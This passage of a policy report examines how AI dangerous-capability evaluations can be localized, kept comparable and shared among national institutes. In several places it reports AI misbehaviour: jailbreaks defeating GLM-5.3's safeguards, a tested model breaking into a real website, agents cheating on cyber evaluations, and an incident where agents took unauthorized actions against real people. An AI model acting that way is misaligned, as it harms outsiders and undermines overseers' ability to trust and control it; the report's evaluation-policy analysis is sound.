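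Chinese researchers have also made the case for localization. The benchmarks C-Eval and CMMLU test general knowledge in Chinese, and their creators wanted to correct an imbalance toward Western languages and values, according to the China Media Project (2025). C-Eval's creators complained that English benchmarks favor knowledge of the countries that produce them, and critics elsewhere make a similar complaint about dangerous-capability tests. Evaluators in both China and the United States have written distinctly national questions about politics but describe the danger from weapons in much the same terms.

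Developers also do some of the testing. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

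### The Network and the New Delhi commitments

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

In December 2025, members of the international network of AI safety institutes met in San Diego and replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". A British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and names the UK as coordinator. This focus makes cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about which dangers matter can still agree on how to keep logs or set a time limit. But it leaves each member to choose which threats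 to test for.

Members describe the Network's purpose differently. The British press release emphasizes public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that American participation aims to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A measure of Chinese state narratives fits the aim of countering authoritarian influence well, but Kenya might be less interested in a joint test with that purpose than in one on mobile-payment fraud.

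The Network's first guidance document, completed for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, covers how to define a test's objective, choose benchmarks, compare results, bring out a model's full ability and keep records. UK AISI's summary of the document doesn't list regional attackers or local baselines among the topics. An institute could address them when it defines its objective, but the summary gives no sign that members have agreed on how to do so.

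In the New Delhi commitments, made at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading AI developers, including Indian ones, voluntarily pledged to strengthen evaluations across languages and local uses. The pledge is meant to make AI work well for more people, especially in developing countries. A company could keep it by checking that a farming assistant gives good advice in Marathi, without testing whether the same model would help a Marathi speaker build a weapon. The money and translators might still help with safety, since the people who check farming advice in Marathi could also check whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Marathi.

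### Ordinary safety tests or dangerous capabilities?

Institutes have mostly localized tests of ordinary safety, such as Singapore's challenge on bias and the Network's multilingual exercise on crime, privacy and copyright. The British, Japanese and US institutes have largely used the same tasks for everyone in their published tests of dangerous capabilities. South Korea's benchmark is the main exception, though it tests only safeguards.

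Keeping the same tasks makes sense for attacks on software used worldwide, but it doesn't excuse the lack of local work on fraud or on access to biological and chemical materials.

The public record probably understates local CBRN evaluations, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. Institutes may be doing more than they publish, since governments have good reasons to keep tests about their own suppliers, borders and power stations secret. The American institute's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and to work with the defense and intelligence agencies, which can run classified ones. Spiez Laboratory's early access to a Swiss model shows that a government can bring in its weapons experts without going through an AI safety institute.

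Cost is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. An institute can translate existing prompts about crime and recruit native speakers to grade them. A local uplift study requires weapons experts, a control group and a secure place to work. The American institute has $10 million a year for all its activities. An institute with less than that will often do better to adopt a foreign test and ask its own police, customs officers or laboratory inspectors what the result means at home, much as Japan did for companies with unpatched software.

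## Keeping localized tests comparable and affordable

An institute can save money by adopting another country's test. Even one that could afford its own may want to use the same test as everyone else, because a score means little without others to compare it with.

### The case for one common test

A developer usually releases the same model in every country and applies one threshold to it. Suppose the model scores 40 percent on a Korean test and 70 percent on an Indian one. The model may be more dangerous in India, or the Indian test may be easier, and we can't tell which from the scores. Shared tasks make results easier to compare. They also let institutes check each other's work, as the Japanese and American institutes could with ExploitBench.

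Separate tests also take up scarce experts' time. Few people know enough about nerve agents to write and grade questions about them. If ten countries each test the same laboratory knowledge, their experts repeat much of the same work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on a policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that similar evaluations across regions also make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders and easier for new ones to enter the market, but it doesn't estimate the savings.

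Developers might also choose the easiest test. Suppose a model is over the danger threshold, and each of five national tests has a 20 percent chance of missing this. If the tests err independently and the developer can publish whichever result it likes, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one test clears the model. Governments could prevent this without settling on a single test, either by naming in advance which test a developer must use or by requiring it to report every result.

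The arguments about comparability and experts are strongest for laboratory technique and shared software. A common test that leaves out local suppliers and payment apps gives comparable scores, but those scores provide no information about either.

### How school tests stay comparable

Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) compares 15-year-olds' mathematics, reading and science across countries. cApStAn (2026), the company that oversees the translations, expects the 2029 round to involve more than 90 translation teams and 120 national versions.

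PISA's comparisons depend on a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the score on a question, $\xi$ is the ability the question should measure, $y$ is a level of that ability, and $g$ is the group, such as speakers of one language. $F$ gives the probability of each score. The equation means that once you know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. Groups can still differ in average ability, but a question violates the condition if it is harder for Finnish speakers than for equally able Spanish speakers. Testers call this violation differential item functioning.

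PISA tries to prevent such differences before the test. Under the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025), two translators work independently on each new question, and the country's team then reconciles their versions. If more than 10 percent of a country's students take the test in a language, outside reviewers also check that translation and every local change. Each country then runs a field trial in which 200 students answer each question in its main test language and at least 100 do so in other sizable ones. The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), which apply to psychological and educational tests generally, also cover the process from preparation to documentation.

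After the test, statisticians look for differences that the translators missed. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* explains that they assign each shared question the same difficulty everywhere, so that it anchors comparisons between countries. If that difficulty fits one country's answers badly, they estimate a separate one for that country. The question still helps measure that country's students, but it no longer links their scores to those of other countries.

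In 2022, 115 of the 125 combinations of country and language kept the international values for over 85 percent of mathematics questions. The link failed for Viet Nam in reading, where 34 of 87 questions needed their own values, but not in mathematics or science. Careful translation therefore doesn't guarantee comparable scores, so testers have to check each subject and language separately.

### An example with 20 common and 10 national questions

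Suppose two countries test the same model with 20 common questions, and each adds 10 of its own. The numbers are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Common questions correct | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| National questions correct | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 22 of 30 (73%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

If both countries set a threshold of 65 percent, the model would exceed it in A and fall below it in B. But the model did equally well on the common questions in both countries, so the whole gap comes from the national questions.

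Country B's questions may be harder for every model, or this model may have an unusual gap in its knowledge of B. To find out which, the institutes can give B's questions to other models that also get about 14 common questions right. If those models typically get about 3 of B's questions right, the questions are harder. If they typically get 8, the first model has a gap.

Suppose the questions turn out to be harder. The simplest form of item response theory, the method that Zhang and colleagues used to study refusals across languages, puts both national sets on one scale:

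$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

The model's ability is $\theta$ and the question's difficulty is $b$. For simplicity, this example assumes that every common question has a difficulty of zero and that the questions within each national set are equally hard. A model that gets 70 percent of the common questions right then has an ability of about 0.85. Its results on the national sets imply a difficulty of about −0.54 for A's questions and 1.69 for B's. If a new model takes only B's questions and gets half of them right, its ability is about 1.69. It would be expected to get about 84 percent of the common questions and 90 percent of A's right, so a score of 50 percent in B is equivalent to about 90 percent in A.

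Comparisons based on common questions can be misleading too. Suppose the model had got only 10 of them right in B's language, missing four that it answered correctly in A's. It might be weaker in B's language, but if other models also miss those four in B's language while doing well on the rest, translation has probably made them harder. Without those four, the model gets 10 of 16 right in both countries.

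A real test would need more than 20 questions, because a model that gets 70 percent right in the long run could easily score from 10 to 18 on a set that small.

### Checking translated AI tests

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran this kind of check in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, giving two translated AI benchmarks, one of arithmetic and one of general knowledge, to just over 100 models each. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Of the remaining questions, 48 percent in arithmetic and 32 percent in general knowledge were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. For a model with an even chance of answering one of these questions correctly, the shift changed that chance by about 38 percentage points on average.

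The ranking of questions by difficulty was somewhat more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in business, the humanities and social science. Agreement between the rankings was 0.65 for the first group and 0.56 for the second, where 1 means an identical order. This modest difference favors using technical questions as the shared part of a test.

Model rankings were more consistent across languages than question difficulties were. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the questions according to their difficulty in one language, then used that half to rank models in another. These rankings typically had a correlation of 0.95 with the full test's rankings in arithmetic and 0.88 in general knowledge. But a threshold depends on a model's score, so a translated test could rank every model correctly and still put one on the wrong side of the threshold. The study included only models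 with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the shifts in difficulty may be smaller for the leading models.

AI evaluators can link versions of a test more easily than PISA can, because a model can take every version and a student rarely can, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out. This works well for two sets of questions in the same language. But if every model scores ten points lower in Swahili, evaluators can't tell from the scores whether the questions are harder or the models are worse at Swahili. An institute can partly avoid this problem by also running its national questions in English, as ROK-FORTRESS did with its Korean settings.

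Finding enough models is harder. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* used at least 3,467 models to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark's questions. An institute that keeps its weapons questions secret may have only a dozen strong models to try them on. Adding hundreds of small models wouldn't help much, because they would fail nearly all the hard questions.

### Why anchors don't work for uplift studies

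Uplift studies have far fewer participants than this method needs. Hong and colleagues had 153 people in their laboratory trial, fewer than PISA's target for a single question in one country's field trial. They calculated afterward that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Checking whether each task was equally hard in two countries would take many more people. Unlike a model, a person also can't take both versions, because learning to grow cells in the first would make the second easier.

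Even with enough participants, using anchors could hide real differences between countries. In a school test, a question is defective if it is harder for equally able students in one country, but in an uplift study the same difference may reflect a lower local baseline, which is part of what evaluators want to measure. Adjusting for the difference, or dropping the tasks where the control groups differed most, would make the two countries look alike when they aren't.

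Countries can still use the same tasks, time limits and rules about which tools the control group may use. They can also anchor the grading by having each country's panel grade the same 20 written plans, mixed in with those from its own participants. If one panel consistently gave those plans lower grades than the other panels did, the evaluators could allow for its strictness when comparing results.

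### Choosing languages and paying for them

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that no one can test every language in depth, and suggests three tiers of coverage.

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A small set of high-priority languages | Full evaluation |
| Basic | Additional languages | Basic evaluation |
| Minimum | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety standard, plus targeted research |

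To choose languages for the top tier, the Forum would consider how many people speak each one, whether dangerous actors use it, what resources exist in it, and whether the set covers different language families and scripts. For coverage in general, it adds regional threat activity and the chance that attackers will exploit weak safeguards. It doesn't name any languages or say how much each criterion should count.

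These criteria can conflict. Spanish has many speakers and plenty of resources, but a model's safeguards may be weaker in a less common language. Testing safeguards in more languages than abilities, as the Forum advises, partly resolves this. In tests of whether a model helps with weapons, threat activity should probably count for more than the number of speakers, which is a better guide to how many ordinary users a failure would affect.

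Costs grow quickly because each combination of language, subject and type of attacker needs its own version of the test. Ten languages, four subjects and three types of attacker make 120 versions. Suppose each version has 30 questions, the model answers each question three times, and two experts each spend ten minutes grading every answer. Grading one model would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Each extra language would add 360 hours.

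Dividing the languages into tiers reduces this. If three languages get full coverage and the other seven are tested with only one type of attacker, the number of versions falls to 64. If one of the four subjects is cyberattacks on shared software, testing that subject only in English reduces the number to 51 and the grading time to 1,530 hours.

A shortage of graders may limit testing more than a shortage of money, since the Forum wants grading to combine native fluency with subject expertise. Ten languages and four subjects make 40 combinations of skills. An institute could pair a native speaker with an expert, but this roughly doubles the staff time. The institute also can't send weapons questions to an ordinary translation agency, because they might leak. AI judges would save time, but people with the same rare skills would have to validate them in each language.

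### The Network's best-practice guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, is the main international attempt to make evaluations comparable. It covers tests graded by software, usually with an AI judge. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then explain why the chosen questions measure it. It also recommends trying a few questions before paying for a full run.

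To keep results comparable, the Network distinguishes how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

This rule allows translation but conflicts with transcreation, which requires new grading criteria. Using the same AI judge in both languages doesn't make the grading comparable, because judges tend to be less accurate outside English.

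The advice on elicitation is also hard to follow with a small national test. The Network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and the rest for the reported result. With 10 national questions, that would leave only two or three for the result. The Network notes that the number of questions usually matters, not the percentage, so an institute could adjust its settings on the common questions and keep all 10 national ones for the final run.

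Reports should give the margin of error and record the model's version, the company serving it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. Evaluators should also keep full logs and compare a sample of the AI judge's grades with human grades. None of this is specific to a country, but without it an institute couldn't tell whether results differed because of the national context or because of how the tests were run.

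The July document mentions languages only in its opening remark that AI now crosses "borders, industries, and languages", although in February 2026 the Network had listed attention to different languages and cultures among its members' points of agreement, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what else it leaves out, including how to build new tests, how to interpret results, red-teaming and uplift studies. An institute localizing an evaluation would need help mainly with these. The Network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI.

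### A common core with national modules

The International Civic and Citizenship Education Study, a school assessment run by the research association IEA, keeps scores comparable while leaving room for local content. Students in every participating country take the same international test. Countries can then add a regional module, such as one on the European Union, and IEA publishes separate reports on the regional results. In 2009, 35 of the 38 participating countries took a European, Latin American or Asian module.

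A dangerous-capability evaluation could work the same way. The common core would cover technical knowledge and shared software, and developers would apply their thresholds to it. National modules would cover topics such as local payment systems and controls on laboratory supplies. Each institute would run the core first and report the module separately, so local questions couldn't change the core score. If two institutes got different core scores for the same model, they would look for a technical fault before comparing their national results.

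Neighboring countries could share a module, as they do in the civics study. A Southeast Asian module on scam centers, for example, would cost each country much less than building its own and would have more questions.

If thresholds apply only to the core, a developer can ignore a bad result on a national module. But if any module can also stop a release, false alarms become common. With ten modules that each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. A reasonable compromise is to run a larger test in that country after a bad module result, and to base any restrictions on the second result.

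The core would also need frequent updates. PISA can reuse most of its old questions because students' abilities change slowly, but AI models improve much faster, as results on the Zero Energy cyber range showed. Once every model gets all the common questions right, they can't link the national modules. Institutes would have to add harder questions while the old ones still separated strong models from weak ones, and replace any that had leaked into training data.

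Finally, if the two or three institutes with the most money write the core, their assumptions about attackers will be in the part that everyone uses and that thresholds depend on. PISA reduces this risk by having national experts review questions throughout development. For the 2022 mathematics test, 68 national centers also rated how relevant the final questions were to students' lives. Similarly, weapons and cyber experts at each of the Network's institutes could review a proposed core and mark the questions that assume a supplier, law or police force their country doesn't have. Those questions would move to a national module.

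## Sharing tests, results and model access between countries

A common core of tests works only if institutes in different countries can use the same questions and see enough of each other's work to trust the results. But some of that material could help an attacker, and some belongs to companies or intelligence agencies. The benefits and risks of sharing depend on the kind of material.

| Material | Who gains | What could go wrong |
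|---|---|---|
| Methods | Institutes with little experience; anyone judging a result | A description of a jailbreak helps attackers |
| Software | Institutes that can't afford to build their own | A fault spreads to everyone who uses it |
| Test items | Institutes without weapons experts | Items give away dangerous details or end up in training data |
| Summary scores | Governments, companies and the public | Scores on national systems point attackers to the weak ones |
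| Raw transcripts | Evaluators checking for errors or cheating | Transcripts contain working attacks and details of the evaluator's systems |
| Intelligence about attackers | Evaluators writing realistic scenarios | A detail exposes a source or an investigation |
| Access to unreleased models | Governments that want to prepare before release | Someone steals the model or misuses a version without safeguards |

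Methods and software are usually the easiest to share. AISI gave away Inspect, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations. But sharing tools can also spread their faults. According to OpenAI, the testing company Irregular mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that it treated as part of the simulation. CyberScoop reports that Irregular also disclosed related incidents involving other labs in the same environment.

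Raw transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, are more informative than scores. Japan's institute needed its logs to discover that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on most tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a score alone may not reveal cheating. But a transcript of a successful attack contains the attack, and it may also reveal information about the evaluator. When AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment in April 2026, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

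### Dangerous details and leaked answers

Test questions and results can both be information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. A question about a late step in making a weapon may have to describe the earlier steps. If an institute announces that a model's safeguards fail in Telugu, attackers learn which language to try.

Canada's institute has published advice on disclosure through ISED, the Canadian department for industry. *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should be as open as they safely can. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose, how they ran it, which version of the model they tested, how uncertain the result is and whether they have a conflict of interest. They should also describe the languages used and any questions whose answers depend on the region, because readers in other countries would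 need to know this.

How much more evaluators disclose should depend on the audience. For the public, ISED suggests describing how they created and checked a sensitive dataset, perhaps with some made-up examples. Trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the Network, could receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need the details of a jailbreak so that they can fix it. Evaluators should share weapons questions only with recipients whom they have vetted and who need them for a legitimate purpose.

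This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how to vet a recipient and who should decide. If institutes shared only with members of the Network, they would exclude India, China and most other countries, however secure those countries' facilities were.

A question that spreads may also stop working as a test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its answer can end up in the training data. The model may then repeat the answer without having the ability the question was meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this contamination is harder to detect in multilingual tests. Most of those tests are translations, so if the English original has leaked, a new Hindi version may be compromised before anyone uses it.

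ISED recommends keeping part of each test private and comparing a model's scores on the two parts. Suppose evaluators divide 400 questions at random into equal public and private sets, and a model answers 80 percent of the public questions correctly but only 55 percent of the private ones. It was probably trained on the public questions or very similar ones. A small private set won't solve the problem, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore expects evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions, and suggests the Network's members are well placed to hold them.

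An institute that keeps its test questions from the public may still reveal them to the developer. When it tests a closed model over the internet, the questions go to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The institute can ask the developer to agree not to keep the questions or, if the developer allows it, run the model on the institute's own machines.

### Export controls, secret sources and translators

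Export law may stop two institutes from sharing a test question even when both want to. The Frontier Model Forum points out that test questions and the technical content behind them may fall under the American International Traffic in Arms Regulations and Export Administration Regulations, or under similar rules elsewhere. Under the American rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. An American institute might therefore need a license before a Kenyan colleague could review a question.

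American export rules generally exempt information that is already public, so the test questions that are easiest to share legally are often ones that other institutes could have written themselves. The Forum gives no example of an exchange that export rules have prevented, so it is hard to say how much these rules matter in practice.

Tests based on classified sources can also be hard to share. If a country's institute builds a test scenario from a plot that the police learned about from an informant, including a detail that few people knew could expose the informant. Intelligence agencies also commonly share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on, so an institute may be unable to use one ally's report in a test that it shares with another.

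A partial solution is for an institute to describe the attacker to its partners without revealing its evidence. Zhang's six attributes for profiling threat actors would work well for this. For example, the institute could say that it is worried about a group of three people with medical training, little money and several months to prepare.

Localized tests are also handled by more people and services than English ones. The Forum warns of leaks through translators, machine-translation services and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted to handle dangerous material. An institute could avoid outside services by translating the tests with an open-weight model on an offline computer and having its own cleared staff correct the results. If it has to use outside translators, it could give each only a few unrelated questions. This limits what any one person can leak, but makes it harder to keep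 technical terms consistent.

### Results that expose a country's weak points

Localized tests can reveal where a country is vulnerable. If ten governments tested a model against copies of their own tax systems and published that it broke into two of them, attackers would know which two to target. An estimate of how often customs officers miss a certain chemical would be just as useful to a smuggler.

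When an institute finds a software flaw, it can tell the supplier and delay publication until the supplier has fixed it. Security researchers have long done this, and in 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how to adapt the practice to AI safeguards. Delay is less useful when the weakness is a shortage of inspectors, which a government might take years to correct. In that case, the institute could publish its method and give the results only to its own government. Foreign partners couldn't check the results, but they would also need them less.

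An exception is a weakness that attackers can exploit from abroad, such as a supplier that ships DNA to other countries without checking the orders. Neighboring governments need to know about that even if the news is embarrassing. But if institutes had to publish everything, a government that expects a bad result might decide not to run the test.

### How secure are the evaluators?

Sharing an unreleased model requires trust in the recipient's security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. It examines seven risks of giving outside evaluators access: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the developer built it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen login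 details, and access that continues after the evaluator's work ends.

The report distinguishes three levels of access. The last column below suggests how an institute might use each level in a localized test.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Possible use in a localized test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Running local questions, safeguard tests and uplift trials |
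| Grey-box | Some internal information and the ability to train the model further | Bringing out more of its ability in a local language |
| White-box | The full model, its training data and its documentation | Searching the training data for leaked questions |

Most localized tests need only black-box access, which exposes the least. But capability tests often require a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and stolen login details for that version would be valuable to an attacker.

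The headline of Compare the Cloud's news account, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, overstates the evidence. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the risks are hypothetical, and most of their examples come from outside model evaluation. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. They also leave out government regulators, so the report isn't evidence that any particular AI safety institute is insecure. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in limiting access, but Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions.

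The report's most practical finding is that evaluators may keep access indefinitely if there are no standard procedures for ending it, as Compare the Cloud explains. Developers could easily fix much of this by giving every account an expiry date. The report also recommends agreeing on common terms and security standards, which would take longer but would make it easier for a developer to work with institutes in many countries.

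AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July incident, in which agents under test at AISI acted against real people and organizations. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. It found no resulting harm in the outside world, but in several cases the attempts had failed because people were careful, not because a technical barrier had stopped them.

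AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work, although some security improvements remained unfinished.

AISI has more money and experience than most institutes, yet it failed to update its precautions as models improved. A smaller institute that received a powerful model without safeguards would need similar controls before its first test. AISI has published what went wrong, which makes it easier for other institutes to copy its changes before they have an accident.

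### A hypothetical case: weaknesses in shared cryptography

Some governments may learn about a shared danger before others. Suppose two American companies are testing unreleased models, and each finds mathematical weaknesses in cryptography used worldwide. Both tell the US government first.

American officials then brief Britain, which can start protecting its most important systems. When the companies finally make a public announcement, they don't name the algorithms or describe their methods.

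Other governments would have only the announcement. They could start replacing their older cryptography sooner, but they couldn't tell which systems to replace first or check for themselves how urgent the threat was. Countries with their own algorithms, such as China and South Korea, also couldn't tell whether the weaknesses extended to those.

The secrecy would have a good reason. Large organizations can take years to replace their cryptography, so publishing the methods would help attackers long before most countries could respond. Skilled mathematicians could work out where to look from the names of the algorithms alone.

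Secrecy might not last, however. If two companies could make such a discovery separately, others with similar models might do the same.

One compromise would be to give each trusted government's cybersecurity agency the names of the affected algorithms but not the methods of attack. The companies would know the weaknesses, but only each country would know where its hospitals, banks and ministries used those algorithms, so the names alone would let it decide what to replace first. Sharing the names with more agencies would increase the chance of a leak, but a leaked name would do much less damage than a leaked method.

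### Depending on other countries' judgments

A country that receives only a test's conclusions has to trust whoever reached them, and it can quickly lose access to anything more. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, with the stated aim of securing American systems before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

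The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the US administration had dropped the request by October 11. The two governments' 2024 agreement to share access to models hadn't prevented the interruption. A separate British agreement with the developers might not have prevented it either, since the White House made its request to them.

Losing access also harms people outside Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. A developer that fixes one can protect users everywhere.

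A foreign judgment can also be hard to interpret. CyberScoop notes reports that the US government doesn't plan to publish its new framework for pre-release model evaluations. If so, foreign governments won't know what a model had to do to pass. Apollo Research (2026) argues that, without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims that advanced models will stay under human control. Apollo tests models professionally and would benefit from such access, but its point applies to any government that has to rely on a developer's claims. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* (Hurel) reports that participants in a RUSI discussion also called for broader participation beyond Western institutions.

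The main argument against wide sharing is that every new recipient might leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each institute with a dangerous finding has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a year. If ten institutes have it and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 percent. How much a leak adds to the danger depends on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway.

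| Finding | Chance that attackers get it within a year if nobody shares it | Chance if ten institutes receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to discover independently | 5% | 22% |
| Easy to discover independently | 50% | 59% |

Sharing adds about 17 points of risk for the hard discovery and 9 for the easy one. The benefit depends on whether the ten countries can act on the information. They can fix a software flaw but not the chemistry of a nerve agent. The case for wide sharing is therefore strongest for flaws that attackers are likely to find soon and defenders can fix. If a model can provide a new way to make a toxin, other governments need to know that it can, but most don't need the instructions.

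The two arguments are partly compatible. A country can avoid depending entirely on foreign judgments without holding the most dangerous details, if it can run some of its own tests and see how others ran theirs. The arguments do conflict over unreleased models, because the access needed for an independent test also creates another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model.

### Tiered access, joint testing and sharing conclusions

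Institutes could limit this risk in three ways.

| Arrangement | What a partner gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | More material as its security and need increase | Politics may decide who gets into the top tier |
| Joint testing on a host's machines | Results from its own questions, without a copy of the model | The host may see the questions and can withdraw access |
| Conclusions only | A verdict or summary score | The partner can't check it or easily adapt it to local conditions |

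Tiered access suits test items, transcripts and jailbreaks, because an institute can give different versions to different recipients. ISED's three audiences are a simple example, though they are advice, not an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum expects a growing need for shared multilingual evaluation infrastructure with controlled access. It sees AI safety institutes as natural partners because they can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities. To limit the influence of politics, institutes could publish the security requirements for each tier and let any country apply.

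Joint testing on a host's machines is better suited to unreleased models. For example, Kenya's institute might write 50 questions about local fraud, then send staff to AISI or a developer's office to run them. The model would stay on the host's machines, and the staff would leave with scores that both sides had checked for sensitive details. The host might see the questions, so Kenya would have to choose ones it could safely reveal. For an open-weight model, the institute could run the whole test in Kenya.

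Existing agreements cover only some of this sharing. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States provides for joint testing, staff exchanges, and shared model access and research. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that year before release. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers best practice and research findings, but AISI's summary doesn't mention model access. In a joint statement the following month, Britain and Germany committed to working together on managing risks from advanced AI.

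In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define how much access is sufficient. The American institute's agreements with developers are voluntary. When it signed them, it was unclear what standards it would apply, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

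Many countries will therefore receive only conclusions about unreleased models for now. Those conclusions would be more useful if the institute that ran the test also reported the figures behind them. In the earlier example, people in Country A succeeded 30 percent of the time with the model and 20 percent without it. If A reports only an uplift of 10 points, Country B can do little with the number. If A reports both success rates, B can replace A's baseline with its own 5 percent and estimate an uplift of 25 points, assuming that people in B would do as well with the model as people in A. Reporting the two rates separately would not help an attacker make a weapon.
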